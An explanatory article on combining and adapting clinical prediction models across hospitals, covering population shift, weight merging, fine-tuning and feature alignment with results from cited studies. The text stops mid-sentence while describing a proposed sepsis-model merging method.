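# Combining the weights of models trained at different hospitals to make one for a new hospital

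## Why a model trained at one hospital fails at another, and what combining weights means

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital data, such as age, laboratory results and diagnoses, to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death within a week. Training one requires data from many patients, and many hospitals have too few. They can borrow a model from another hospital (a source model), but it is often less accurate at the new hospital (the target site). One remedy is to average the weights of several source models, which are the numbers each model learned in training, giving each model a share in the average, and then adjust the result to local patients.

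A model can lose much of its accuracy at a new hospital, even one in the same city. In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a slow, gentle form of dialysis for patients too ill to tolerate the ordinary kind. About half of the adults who receive it die. They trained a model to predict, before treatment started, who would benefit. They counted the outcome as good if the patient's kidneys recovered or the patient moved on to ordinary hemodialysis, and as bad if the patient died or moved to comfort care. After training on 1,268 treatment sessions at UCLA, the model had an AUROC of 0.835 on 425 other UCLA sessions (95% confidence interval 0.797 to 0.870). On 1,788 sessions at Cedars-Sinai, also in Los Angeles, its AUROC was 0.633 (0.606 to 0.659).

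AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a good outcome to a randomly chosen patient who did well than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The dialysis model ranked about five in six such pairs correctly at UCLA and fewer than two in three at Cedars-Sinai.

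Performance dropped in both directions. A model trained on Cedars-Sinai patients did well there and worse on 2,149 sessions from UCLA, though the study's main text does not include the size of that drop.

Most models lose less than this. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that predicted deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 had tested their model at a hospital that contributed no training data. In those tests, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average and by more than 0.05 in about half of them. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. A model may also transfer well from one hospital to another when the reverse transfer works less well. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a study of three Dutch hospitals, the model from OLVG scored 0.705 at Maasstad, where the local model scored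 0.709. The Maasstad model scored 0.689 at OLVG, where the local model scored 0.740. This is probably because OLVG's patients include many like those at Maasstad, but the reverse is not true.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, but it predicted about 353 cancers in total and 434 women had one. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91 but steer even the women at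 highest risk away from the surgery they need. A hospital can recalibrate a model by refitting its probabilities to local outcomes, but the usual method keeps patients in the same order, so it could not have restored the AUROC that the dialysis model lost.

### What a model's parameters are

Logistic regression is a simple model that multiplies each input by a number (a coefficient), adds up the products and a constant (the intercept), and turns the total into a probability. As an invented example, a model that predicts death in intensive care at hospital A has two inputs, age (in decades above 60) and blood lactate (in millimoles per litre), which rises when tissues run short of oxygen.

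log-odds of death = −2.0 + 0.40 × age + 0.30 × lactate

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A patient of 70 with a lactate of 4 has log-odds of −2.0 + 0.40 + 1.20 = −0.40, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^0.40) converts to a probability of 40%. The numbers −2.0, 0.40 and 0.30 are the model's parameters. Each can be interpreted separately. For example, an extra decade of age multiplies the odds of death by e^0.40, about 1.5. Machine-learning papers usually call parameters "weights", which is easy to confuse with the other use of the word, for the share each model gets in an average.

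A neural network chains many such sums together. Suppose it has three inputs, a middle layer of four units, and one output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The output is a weighted sum of the four results plus another constant. The middle layer has 16 parameters and the output has 5, for a total of 21. Networks that analyze medical images have millions. No individual parameter has a clinical meaning, and quite different sets of 21 values can produce the same predictions.

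Some models have no such list of weights. Besides logistic regression, Zamanzadeh and colleagues tried three kinds of model built from decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions. Trees trained at two hospitals branch in different places, so they can't be averaged position by position.

### Three kinds of population shift

Population shift is any difference between source and target patients that affects a model. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to classify these differences, which is by the part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y that has changed.

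In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between hospitals, but the risk for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Such a model can fail where the source hospital had little data, since a line fitted to 50-year-olds may miss how steeply risk climbs after 80. Data from hospitals with older patients can fix this, because it shows the same relation between inputs and risk at the ages missing from the original data. Covariate shift can change AUROC even for a model that predicts every risk correctly, because patients who are about equally ill are harder to rank.

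Prevalence shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common while the patients who have it look the same. If a model that estimates the chance of influenza from symptoms is built in January and used in April, fewer patients will have influenza, but those who do will cough and run fevers as before. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) gives season as one common cause and the way a study selects its patients as another. If 20% of the source patients had influenza and 10% of the target patients do, the overall odds have dropped from 1/4 to 1/9, so every predicted odds needs to be multiplied by 4/9. In a logistic regression, that means adding −0.81 to the intercept. To make this correction, the hospital needs its own rate of the outcome, which data from elsewhere cannot supply.

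Prevalence shift does not explain the dialysis result. Good outcomes were about as common at UCLA (53.9%) as at Cedars-Sinai (55.2%), and a pure prevalence shift would not change AUROC.

Concept shift is the hard case because the same inputs carry a different risk at the new hospital. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, with a prescription for the drug donepezil among its inputs. At a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, a prescription means that severe dementia is close. At a clinic that prescribes at the first signs, it means much less, so the model will raise false alarms there. More records from late-prescribing clinics would only make the wrong coefficient more precise. It would help to add data from clinics that prescribe as the target clinic does, or to replace the input with a biomarker whose meaning stays the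 same. Admission policy can have a similar effect even when treatment doesn't change. If a specialised hospital admits heart-failure patients only when they are very ill or also have severe asthma, its asthma patients will have milder heart failure than the rest, and a model trained there will predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once, as the two in Los Angeles did. The median patient was 60 at UCLA and 66 at Cedars-Sinai. Liver disease was more common at UCLA (72% against 59%), and severe infection was more common at Cedars-Sinai (72% against 59%). UCLA also recorded more laboratory tests, and the number of times staff had measured something was one of the candidate inputs. Where Cedars-Sinai lacked an input, the researchers filled in a typical UCLA value. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats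 a change in what staff record, and when, as both covariate shift and concept shift. Zamanzadeh and colleagues also suspect the laboratory records as a cause, but they ran no test to separate it from the others.

A model trained on both hospitals' patients reached 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai, far above the borrowed model's 0.633, and 0.770 at UCLA, below the 0.835 of the model trained on UCLA patients alone. The comparison is rough because the joint model could use only inputs that every group had, and its training data included UCLA patients who never received this dialysis.

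In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested how adding data from other hospitals affects predictions of death in intensive care, using 12 US hospitals. They measured how different two hospitals were by training a classifier to tell their patients apart. At one hospital, a logistic regression trained on local data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. When adding data from other sites gives a worse model than local data alone, the effect is called negative transfer. The differences are small, and at another hospital a neural network improved slightly even with data from the dissimilar sites. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict which hospitals would transfer badly, so comparing these summary statistics is a poor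 way to choose which hospitals to take data from.

### Merging two small models

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one model with a weighted sum:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Kθ_K

θ₁ is the full list of parameters of source model 1, K is the number of source models, and each α is a mixing coefficient, the share given to one source model. The shares usually sum to one. If they all equal 1/K, the result is a plain average.

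Suppose hospital B has a model with the same inputs, in the same units, and parameters −1.0, 0.20 and 0.50. Give A a share of 0.7 and B a share of 0.3:

- intercept: 0.7 × (−2.0) + 0.3 × (−1.0) = −1.70
- age: 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.34
- lactate: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.36

For a 70-year-old patient with a lactate of 4, model A gives 40% and model B gives 77%. The merged model gives a log-odds of −1.70 + 0.34 + 1.44 = 0.08, or 52%. Averaging the two probabilities with the same shares gives 51%. The figures are close because merging logistic regressions is the same as averaging their log-odds. Neural networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, so averaging their weights is not the same as averaging their outputs, and the average of two good networks can be a bad one.

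Whether the merged numbers make sense depends on why A and B differ. *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared medical center data* (Jonker, Pazira and Coolen, 2025) traces the differences between medical centres to particular parameters. If only the mix of patients differs, the same intercept and coefficients hold everywhere, so A and B differ by chance and a well-chosen average varies less than either. A difference in the average outcome changes the intercept, which the target hospital can re-estimate from its own patients. If lactate carries a different risk at the two hospitals, the merged coefficient of 0.36 is right for neither. It may still be about right for a third hospital whose true coefficient lies between theirs, so the choice of shares matters a great deal. The target hospital can also fine-tune the merged model by continuing its training on local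 patients.

The merged model then has to beat the single-source baselines, A alone and B alone, on the target site's own patients. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging fine-tuned networks outside medicine, building a merged model took seconds and testing each one took about a minute. Without test data, a merge is "a blind guess". This is awkward for a hospital that is short of patients, because it needs some of them for the test.

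### What leaves each hospital

Merging is one of several ways to learn from many hospitals. These methods differ in what each source hospital must share and in how many models must run for each new patient.

| Method | What leaves each source hospital | Models running at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Patient records | One |
| Ensemble | Predictions, or the whole trained model | One per source |
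| One-shot merging | Parameters, once | One |
| Multi-round averaging | Parameters, in every round | One |

Pooled training, which trains one model on all the hospitals' records, is often the most accurate method and the hardest to get permission for. An ensemble keeps the source models separate and averages their predictions. If the source hospitals will not release their models, the new patient's data must be sent to them, and they send back predictions. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods for predicting kidney injury after heart surgery, with training data from 23 US hospitals. On later patients, the hospitals' own models had an AUROC of 0.770, combinations of the separate models' predictions had 0.826 to 0.841, and the pooled model had 0.856. Small hospitals gained most, and five of the 23 had too few cases to train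 a model. All 23 were acute hospitals doing the same kind of surgery, which probably made borrowing from other hospitals' data and models easier than it was in the dialysis study.

Multi-round averaging is the usual form of federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without sharing records. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* describes the standard procedure. A central server sends the same starting model to every site, each site trains its copy on its own patients, and the server averages the returned parameters, counting larger sites more heavily. The server then sends out the average, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. Jonker and colleagues prefer a single round for hospitals because every local analysis takes medical and technical staff time.

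One-shot merging does not need the source hospitals to take part if their models' parameters are already public. Few researchers have worked under that condition. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Data Gaps in Healthcare*, reviewed 55 studies that transferred knowledge from one set of structured medical data to another. In 47 of them, the researchers had unrestricted access to the source records. Only one study started from an outside model without any of its training data.

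## Adapting a single source model to local patients

A hospital can adapt a single source model in several ways, and a merged model is worth building only if it beats the best of them. The table lists the options roughly in order of how many local patients they need.

| Option | What changes | What the source hospital provides |
|---|---|---|
| Use as it is | Nothing | The model, or only its predictions |
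| Reset the alarm threshold | The predicted risk that sets off an alarm | The model, or only its predictions |
| Head-only fine-tuning | The parameters of the last layers | The model's structure and parameters |
| Full fine-tuning | All parameters | The model's structure and parameters |
| Training on source and local data together | All parameters | Patient records |
| Training from scratch | All parameters, from random starting values | Nothing |

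A network's features are the numbers its middle units output. In the 21-parameter network described earlier, head-only fine-tuning freezes the 16 parameters of the middle layer and refits the 5 parameters of the output layer on local patients, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression on fixed features. Full fine-tuning updates all 21 parameters, starting from the source model's values. It usually uses a low learning rate (small steps) so that training on a few local patients doesn't erase what the network learned elsewhere.

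Fine-tuning only the five parameters in the head takes fewer patients than fine-tuning all 21, but it can't correct a feature that is wrong for the new hospital. If a middle unit blends lactate and blood pressure in proportions that suit only the source hospital, giving the blend more or less weight will not separate them.

### Using the model as it is, or moving the threshold

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared three ways to reuse a COVID-19 screening model in the emergency departments of four NHS trusts, which are groups of public hospitals in the UK. At each trust they trained a small neural network on vital signs and routine blood tests, and set its alarm threshold to catch 85% of infected patients. They then tested each model at the other three trusts unchanged, with a threshold reset on local patients, and after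 full fine-tuning on a random half of the local training data. They assumed that the source trust would not release its patient data or the averages it used to standardise the inputs, so each target trust used its own averages.

The table gives averages over the three borrowed models at each trust. The "local" column is for a model trained on all of the trust's own training data.

| Target trust | AUROC, as is | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, local | Sensitivity, as is | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
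|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

The models from other hospitals ranked patients nearly as well as the local ones, but their thresholds did not transfer. At Portsmouth they detected only 67% of infected patients instead of the intended 85%, and a new threshold raised that to 79%. Moving the threshold to detect more cases also causes more false alarms, and it does not change the AUROC or the predicted risks. A hospital that wants to tell patients their risks therefore has to correct the calibration separately.

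Fine-tuning raised the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020. The local models still did better at three trusts, though they were trained on twice as much local data. The exception was Bedfordshire, which had only 705 training patients, 85 of them infected. Starting from another hospital's model should help most when local data is this scarce, but the Bedfordshire test set had just 29 infected patients, and the confidence interval for the fine-tuned models ran from 0.829 to 1.000.

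Yang and colleagues call all the methods clinically effective because at least 95.9% of the patients each method cleared were free of the virus. This is a low bar. Only 4.4% of Birmingham's test patients were infected, so a method that cleared everyone would have reached 95.6%.

A ready-to-use model also has an advantage that AUROC doesn't measure. A hospital could have used it before seeing its first COVID-19 patient, while every other option required local cases.

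### Training on both hospitals' records

If the source hospital shares its records, the target site can use pooled training, but the larger hospital may then dominate. Feature alignment adds a penalty that pushes the network to produce similar features for the two groups of patients:

total loss = source loss + target loss + λ × alignment loss

A loss is a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The first two terms are the prediction errors on each hospital's patients, and λ sets the weight of the alignment penalty. Two common choices for this penalty are maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and correlation alignment (CORAL).

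MMD uses a similarity score for pairs of patients, which is 1 when their features are identical and falls towards 0 as their features differ more. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two source patients, plus the average between two target patients, minus twice the average between a source patient and a target patient. It is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of features and grows as the distributions differ more. CORAL compares only how the features vary together, by adding up the squared differences between the two hospitals' feature covariance matrices.

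Alignment suits covariate shift but can't by itself correct concept shift, because two hospitals can have identical feature distributions even when the same features imply different risks at each. The network learns the local relation between features and risk only from the target loss. Alignment can also do harm if the outcome is much more common at one hospital, since forcing the two distributions to match may give sick and healthy patients similar features.

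### The sepsis study in three databases

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, tested every option in the table except resetting the threshold. They used 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases: HiRID, from a hospital in Bern; MIMIC-IV, from a hospital in Boston; and eICU, from many US hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in about 5% of stays. The models predicted sepsis six hours ahead from hourly vital signs and laboratory results.

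The researchers studied transfers in both directions between HiRID and each of two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They skipped transfers between those two databases because some patients might be in both. For each transfer, they trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans the hours for short patterns; InceptionTime, a deeper convolutional network; and an LSTM, a neural network that reads the hours in order and keeps a running memory. They repeated the experiments with 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the target's training stays.

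Each cell below gives the AUROC of the CNN, InceptionTime and the LSTM, in that order.

| Source → target | Source model used directly | Local training, 5% of data | Local training, 100% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.676 / 0.647 / 0.655 | 0.567 / 0.634 / 0.650 | 0.748 / 0.767 / 0.720 |
| eICU → HiRID | 0.689 / 0.661 / 0.647 | 0.567 / 0.634 / 0.650 | 0.748 / 0.767 / 0.720 |
| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.665 / 0.627 / 0.642 | 0.523 / 0.495 / 0.589 | 0.750 / 0.755 / 0.736 |
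| HiRID → eICU | 0.610 / 0.597 / 0.614 | 0.624 / 0.612 / 0.634 | 0.702 / 0.703 / 0.701 |

With all the local data, local training beat the unmodified source model everywhere, by 0.059 to 0.128. With 5% of the data, the source model was usually better, by more than 0.1 for the CNNs at HiRID and MIMIC-IV, but local training was already slightly ahead at eICU. That 5% is about 1,200 stays at HiRID, 2,600 at MIMIC-IV and 5,000 at eICU.

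Tranchellini and colleagues then grouped the local datasets by size and ranked the strategies by their average scores. They used AUROC and the normalised area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of a model's alarms are correct and equals 1 for random guessing.

- Small (up to 8,000 stays): full fine-tuning came first, followed by pooled training.
- Medium (8,000 to 32,000 stays): the two kinds of feature alignment came first.
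- Large (over 32,000 stays): pooled training had the best AUROC and training from scratch had the best precision-recall score. Among CNNs alone, full fine-tuning was best.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning "consistently underperforms", which seems to contradict this ranking, but it uses "fine-tuning" to mean updating only the final layers. It uses "retraining" to mean starting from the source model's parameters and updating all of them, which most other studies would also call fine-tuning. This full fine-tuning was among the best methods. The comparison favours it a little, because the researchers gave it stronger protection against overfitting, with smaller steps and more dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

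Feature alignment probably has only a small lead in the medium group. The paper's introduction gives AUROC gains of 3 to 8% over both kinds of fine-tuning, but the abstract of the preprint, *Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift*, gives an average of 0.720 for MMD alignment, 0.719 for full fine-tuning and 0.712 for pooled training. A hospital that can get a model's parameters but not the records used to train it may therefore lose very little.

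The size groups also need careful interpretation. The smallest local dataset, 5% of HiRID, still contained roughly 75 stays with sepsis, more than many small hospitals could collect for a rarer outcome. No HiRID dataset reached 32,000 stays, so the ranking for large targets is based only on models transferred from HiRID to the two American databases.

The researchers adapted source models from both MIMIC-IV and eICU to HiRID, but they adapted each one separately and did not test a merged model. The study's results are useful here as single-source baselines.

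### Why changing only the last layers can fall short

Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, found a similar result when predicting a different outcome, death in intensive care. They started with an LSTM trained in Boston on 16 routine variables and retrained different parts of it on databases from Amsterdam, Bern (HiRID) and the United States (eICU).

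| Target | Used directly | Head-only | LSTM layer only | Full | From scratch (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.926 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| HiRID | 0.868 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.971 |

On the Amsterdam and eICU data, retraining only the layer that processes the patient's hourly data worked as well as retraining everything, while retraining only the final layers did worse. This suggests that the model's learned features had to change. On HiRID, where five of the 16 inputs were missing and the researchers replaced them with constants, the three strategies performed similarly.

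Some of the gain may have come from rescaling the inputs rather than from further training. The directly used model kept the input scaling from Boston, while every retrained model used scaling computed from local data. A network trained with Boston's averages can fail badly when the local ones differ, so rescaling may explain part of Amsterdam's jump from 0.489. The researchers did not test rescaling alone. All the scores are also inflated because the models used data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when dying patients are easiest to recognise. When the researchers moved this window 24 hours earlier for the fully fine-tuned models, the AUROC fell to between 0.824 and 0.906.

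The team ran the same experiment for discharge within 48 hours, and the source model gave no clear benefit. Training from scratch scored 0.823 in Amsterdam, 0.716 at eICU and 0.759 at HiRID, against 0.815, 0.698 and 0.734 for full fine-tuning. After they allowed for the many overlapping predictions from each stay, the differences were small and did not all favour the same method. Discharge depends on free beds and each unit's policy as well as the patient's condition, so this looks like concept shift. A hospital can't assume that a source model that helps with one outcome will help with another.

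Head-only fine-tuning can work if the source features already suit the target patients. Mantha, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Machine Learning to the Prediction of Cancer-Associated Venous Thromboembolism*, retrained only the output layer of a model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients, using about 5,000 patients from a second cohort. The model's concordance index, a version of AUROC for outcomes that happen over time, rose from 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.72 for a new model trained on the same patients. The intervals around these scores overlapped widely, and both cohorts came from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, so there was little shift to correct.

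The opposite extreme is a source model trained without any medical data. *Classification of cystoid macular edema status from retinal vasculitis fluorescein angiography images* started with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Retraining only the network's classifier gave a validation AUROC of 0.597, while also retraining at least the last block of layers gave about 0.80.

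### A shared model of health records

Another way to reduce the need for local data is to share a large general model and adapt it to each task. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a public model of 141 million parameters, trained to predict the next entry in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The study used the model to predict eight outcomes, including death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and severe anaemia, at two other hospitals. These were the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, where the median age of inpatients was 7, and the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV, where it was 56.

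They used the model in two ways. In the first, they froze it and fitted a logistic regression on its features for each outcome, which is head-only fine-tuning. In the second, they continued training the model to predict the next entry, now on local records, and then fitted the same regressions. The extra training, called continued pretraining, updates all the parameters but needs no outcome labels. They compared both approaches with a gradient boosting machine, a strong model built from decision trees, trained on all the local data.

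| Hospital | Local tree model | Frozen shared model | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Boston | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

These are average AUROCs over the eight outcomes. The frozen model's lead was not statistically significant at either hospital (P = 0.18 and 0.23), but the lead after continued pretraining was (P = 0.002 and 0.006). The gap was much wider with few labelled patients. After continued pretraining, the model needed on average only 128 labelled examples to match the tree model trained on the full set, which was more than a hundred times larger.

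The method is harder for a small hospital than the figure of 128 examples suggests. Where there were enough cases, half of those examples were patients with the outcome. About 0.6% of SickKids inpatients died, so finding 64 deaths would take about 11,000 admissions. The researchers also used the full validation set to choose settings, assuming a hospital would have one. Continued pretraining needs many unlabelled records, and SickKids had records from 1.8 million patients.

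Adaptation worked less well in a later test. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *FoMoH*, moved a different network, also trained at Stanford, to Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They kept the network frozen and fitted a logistic regression for each outcome on local patients. Across their tasks, the adapted model did worse than the same kind of network pretrained at Columbia, and worse than ordinary models trained for each outcome. One reason may be that the hospitals keep records differently. Columbia patients had on average 118.4 distinct events a year, and Stanford patients had 28.6.

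Neither study found a significant overall advantage for a frozen outside model over a good local one, and only Guo and colleagues tried adapting the outside model to local records first. With small samples, the frozen model beat the tree model in Toronto and Boston but not in New York. Guo and colleagues also trained a model of the same design at each of their two hospitals and moved it to the other. The Stanford model did better than both, with and without continued pretraining, and they suggest this is because it was trained on a larger and more varied group of patients.

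### Fine-tuning one model on many cohorts

A single model can also learn from several sources in turn. In *A multi-source domain fine-tuning framework for deep generalization performance*, Zvuloni, Gagliardi and colleagues (2025) started from a large pretrained model, such as one trained on millions of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from a Brazilian telehealth network. They fine-tuned it on several smaller datasets from other places and tested it on datasets not used in its training. Across ECGs and electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity), they used 14 datasets for four tasks: identifying sex, estimating age, detecting atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and staging sleep.

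The model fine-tuned on several datasets beat the single-source one in 23 of 24 experiments, by up to 35%. Fine-tuning on more datasets also reduced the distance, measured in the network's features, between the unseen data and the main training data. MMD and CORAL are designed to reduce this distance directly, but here it shrank without any data from the target.

Zvuloni and colleagues conclude that the variety of training data matters more than the quantity, but their models trained on more datasets also had more recordings. Their approach also required gathering the recordings in one place, so it isn't merging. It does show that one set of parameters can hold what a model learns from several populations. A merging method would have to achieve this without the recordings.

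More sources do not help every hospital equally. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers seven hospitals, five academic and two community. Training across all of them raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average for both types. For the community hospitals, pretraining on community hospitals alone raised it slightly more, by 0.05. Fine-tuning the shared model on more community data made it steadily worse at the academic hospitals. This effect, sometimes called catastrophic forgetting, matters mainly if a hospital intends to pass its fine-tuned model on as a source for another hospital.

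### When local training catches up

A learning curve shows whether a hospital still needs the source model. It plots a model's score on a fixed set of held-out local patients against the number of local patients used for training. A source model used directly is a horizontal line because it isn't trained on local patients. A model trained from scratch on local patients usually starts below that line and climbs, and it matches the source model's score where the two cross.

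In the sepsis study, the CNN trained from scratch on MIMIC-IV scored 0.523 with 5% of the data, 0.686 with 10% and 0.751 with 50%. The source model from HiRID scored 0.665, so the local model overtook it somewhere between 2,600 and 5,100 stays. At HiRID, the local CNN scored 0.567, 0.679, 0.675 and 0.699 with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data. It passed the MIMIC-IV model (0.676) at about 10%, or 2,400 stays, dipped just below it at 20%, and passed the eICU model (0.689) only after that. The amount of local data needed to beat a source model therefore depends on both the source and target hospitals. The dip at 20% is probably noise from a single training run, which is a good reason to repeat the training at each sample size. Guo and colleagues drew 20 different samples at each size.

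The horizontal line is easy to beat, so a fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned source model, whose curve also rises with more local data. Tranchellini and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned CNNs beat CNNs trained from scratch at nearly every size, though the advantage was smaller for the other two networks. In *PULSE-ICU* (2025), a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV had an average AUROC of only about 0.65 on other databases. After fine-tuning on 30% of the local data, it beat models trained from scratch on all of the local data, except on eICU. Models from several sites show the same pattern. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), the model from two other institutions generally outperformed local training when there were few local records, but local training approached or passed it as the number of records grew.

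Stopping training too early can exaggerate the advantage of fine-tuning over training from scratch. In *Transfer learning in ECG diagnosis*, models trained from scratch on several larger datasets matched the fine-tuned ones, but only after 30 to 35 passes through the data. On the two small datasets, fine-tuning was clearly better.

*Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* (Yang, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained at one site could measure freezing of gait, the sudden halts in walking that affect people with Parkinson's disease, at others. The model was trained on movement-sensor data from Leuven, Belgium, and tested on six other cohorts. It was scored on its agreement with experts about the share of time spent frozen, where 1 is perfect. The Leuven model averaged 0.562 unchanged and 0.732 after fine-tuning on 50 minutes of local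 data, and more data added little. A model trained from scratch on the same 50 minutes averaged 0.645. Averages over many hospitals can hide those where starting from another hospital's model hurts performance.

But in three of the six cohorts, the model trained from scratch outperformed the fine-tuned one, scoring 0.961 against 0.838 in the Twente cohort. Differences in equipment may explain some of this negative transfer. Two of the three cohorts used a single sensor, while the Leuven model was trained on data from five.

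A few hundred patients can be enough when the task is easy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, moved a sepsis model from Boston to a Shanghai hospital with 453 usable patients. Their neural network scored 0.86 when used directly, 0.92 when trained on local patients alone and 0.93 after fine-tuning. The task was easier than the one in the three-database study because the inputs included antibiotic use, which is part of their definition of sepsis.

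### What overfitting looks like

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training patients that do not hold for others. If three of the ten patients who died happened to have low sodium, a network with enough parameters can treat low sodium as a sign of death. Usually, the error on the training patients keeps falling while the error on held-out patients starts to rise, and many researchers stop training at that point. Another symptom is that results vary widely with the sample or the random starting values. Pardo and colleagues trained their mortality model from scratch several times on each database, and although most runs on eICU scored around 0.95, one scored 0.77. That run failed to learn, which is not strictly overfitting, but the failure also came from having few deaths to learn from. It did not occur when training started from the source model.

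In the sepsis study, InceptionTime scored 0.495, no better than guessing, when trained on 5% of MIMIC-IV, a sample with about 140 sepsis cases. Trained on all the data, it scored 0.755. A local model can therefore be useless because the hospital has too few patients, even when the same network would work well at a larger hospital.

Overfitting is harder to notice when the test patients closely resemble the training patients. In *Assessing the Generalizability of Foundation Models for the Recognition of Motor Examinations*, a study of Parkinson's disease, full fine-tuning scored best on held-out parts of the training dataset. On a separate clinical dataset, partial fine-tuning, which keeps some parameters frozen, did better. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.48, compared with 0.43 for full fine-tuning and 0.33 for training from scratch.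 The fully fine-tuned model had probably adapted to details of the first dataset that the second did not share.

For a small hospital, fine-tuning only the head may change the model too little, while fine-tuning the whole model may fit noise. Chen and colleagues compromised by freezing the first three of six layers, training the rest, and then unfreezing all six for a final round. Jeanselme and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did not reliably outperform logistic regression on frozen features, even with 100,000 labelled patients. Full fine-tuning worsened some predictions of rare conditions, which they suspect was due to overfitting to the few positive cases.

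A hospital also needs patient data to choose between these recipes. It needs some patients to fit the model, some to decide when to stop training and how much of the model to freeze, and others, used for neither purpose, to test the result. If it has 85 cases in all, as Bedfordshire had in its training set, a split of 60, 20 and 20% leaves 17 for the test.

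## Checking that several source models can be combined

A hospital with two or more usable source models can merge them only if each parameter position has the same role in every model. Software will often compute the weighted sum even when the positions don't match, and the result will still look like a model. The checks below are best made in order, because a failure in an early one can make the later ones pointless.

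| Check | What goes wrong if it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters obtainable | There is nothing to average | The paper has no model file or only part of the equation |
| Same inputs, units and scaling | The sum mixes coefficients for different quantities | A source model does badly on local patients, or one of its coefficients is several times smaller or larger than in the others |
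| Same outcome definition | The merged model predicts something between two outcomes | The predicted number of cases is wrong, though the AUROC may look fine |
| Same architecture | Positions do not correspond | The software usually stops with an error |
| Same starting point before training (neural networks only) | Units in a different order cancel out | The merged model is near chance, though each source model works |

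### A proposal that stopped at the first check

Komolafe, Morales Zarate and colleagues (2025), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis*, proposed merging published sepsis models for use in hospitals with limited resources. Their method, Feature-Aligned Transfer Learning (FATL), starts with a literature review to find the inputs that many studies consider important. The next steps are to harmonise the definitions and units of those inputs and to combine the models' parameters. The first formula is the weighted sum shown earlier, with W′ₜ for the target model's starting parameters and Wᵢ for the parameters of source model i. The paper describes α as a source model's relevance to the target task but gives no rule for setting it. The second formula adds a filter and a bias term:

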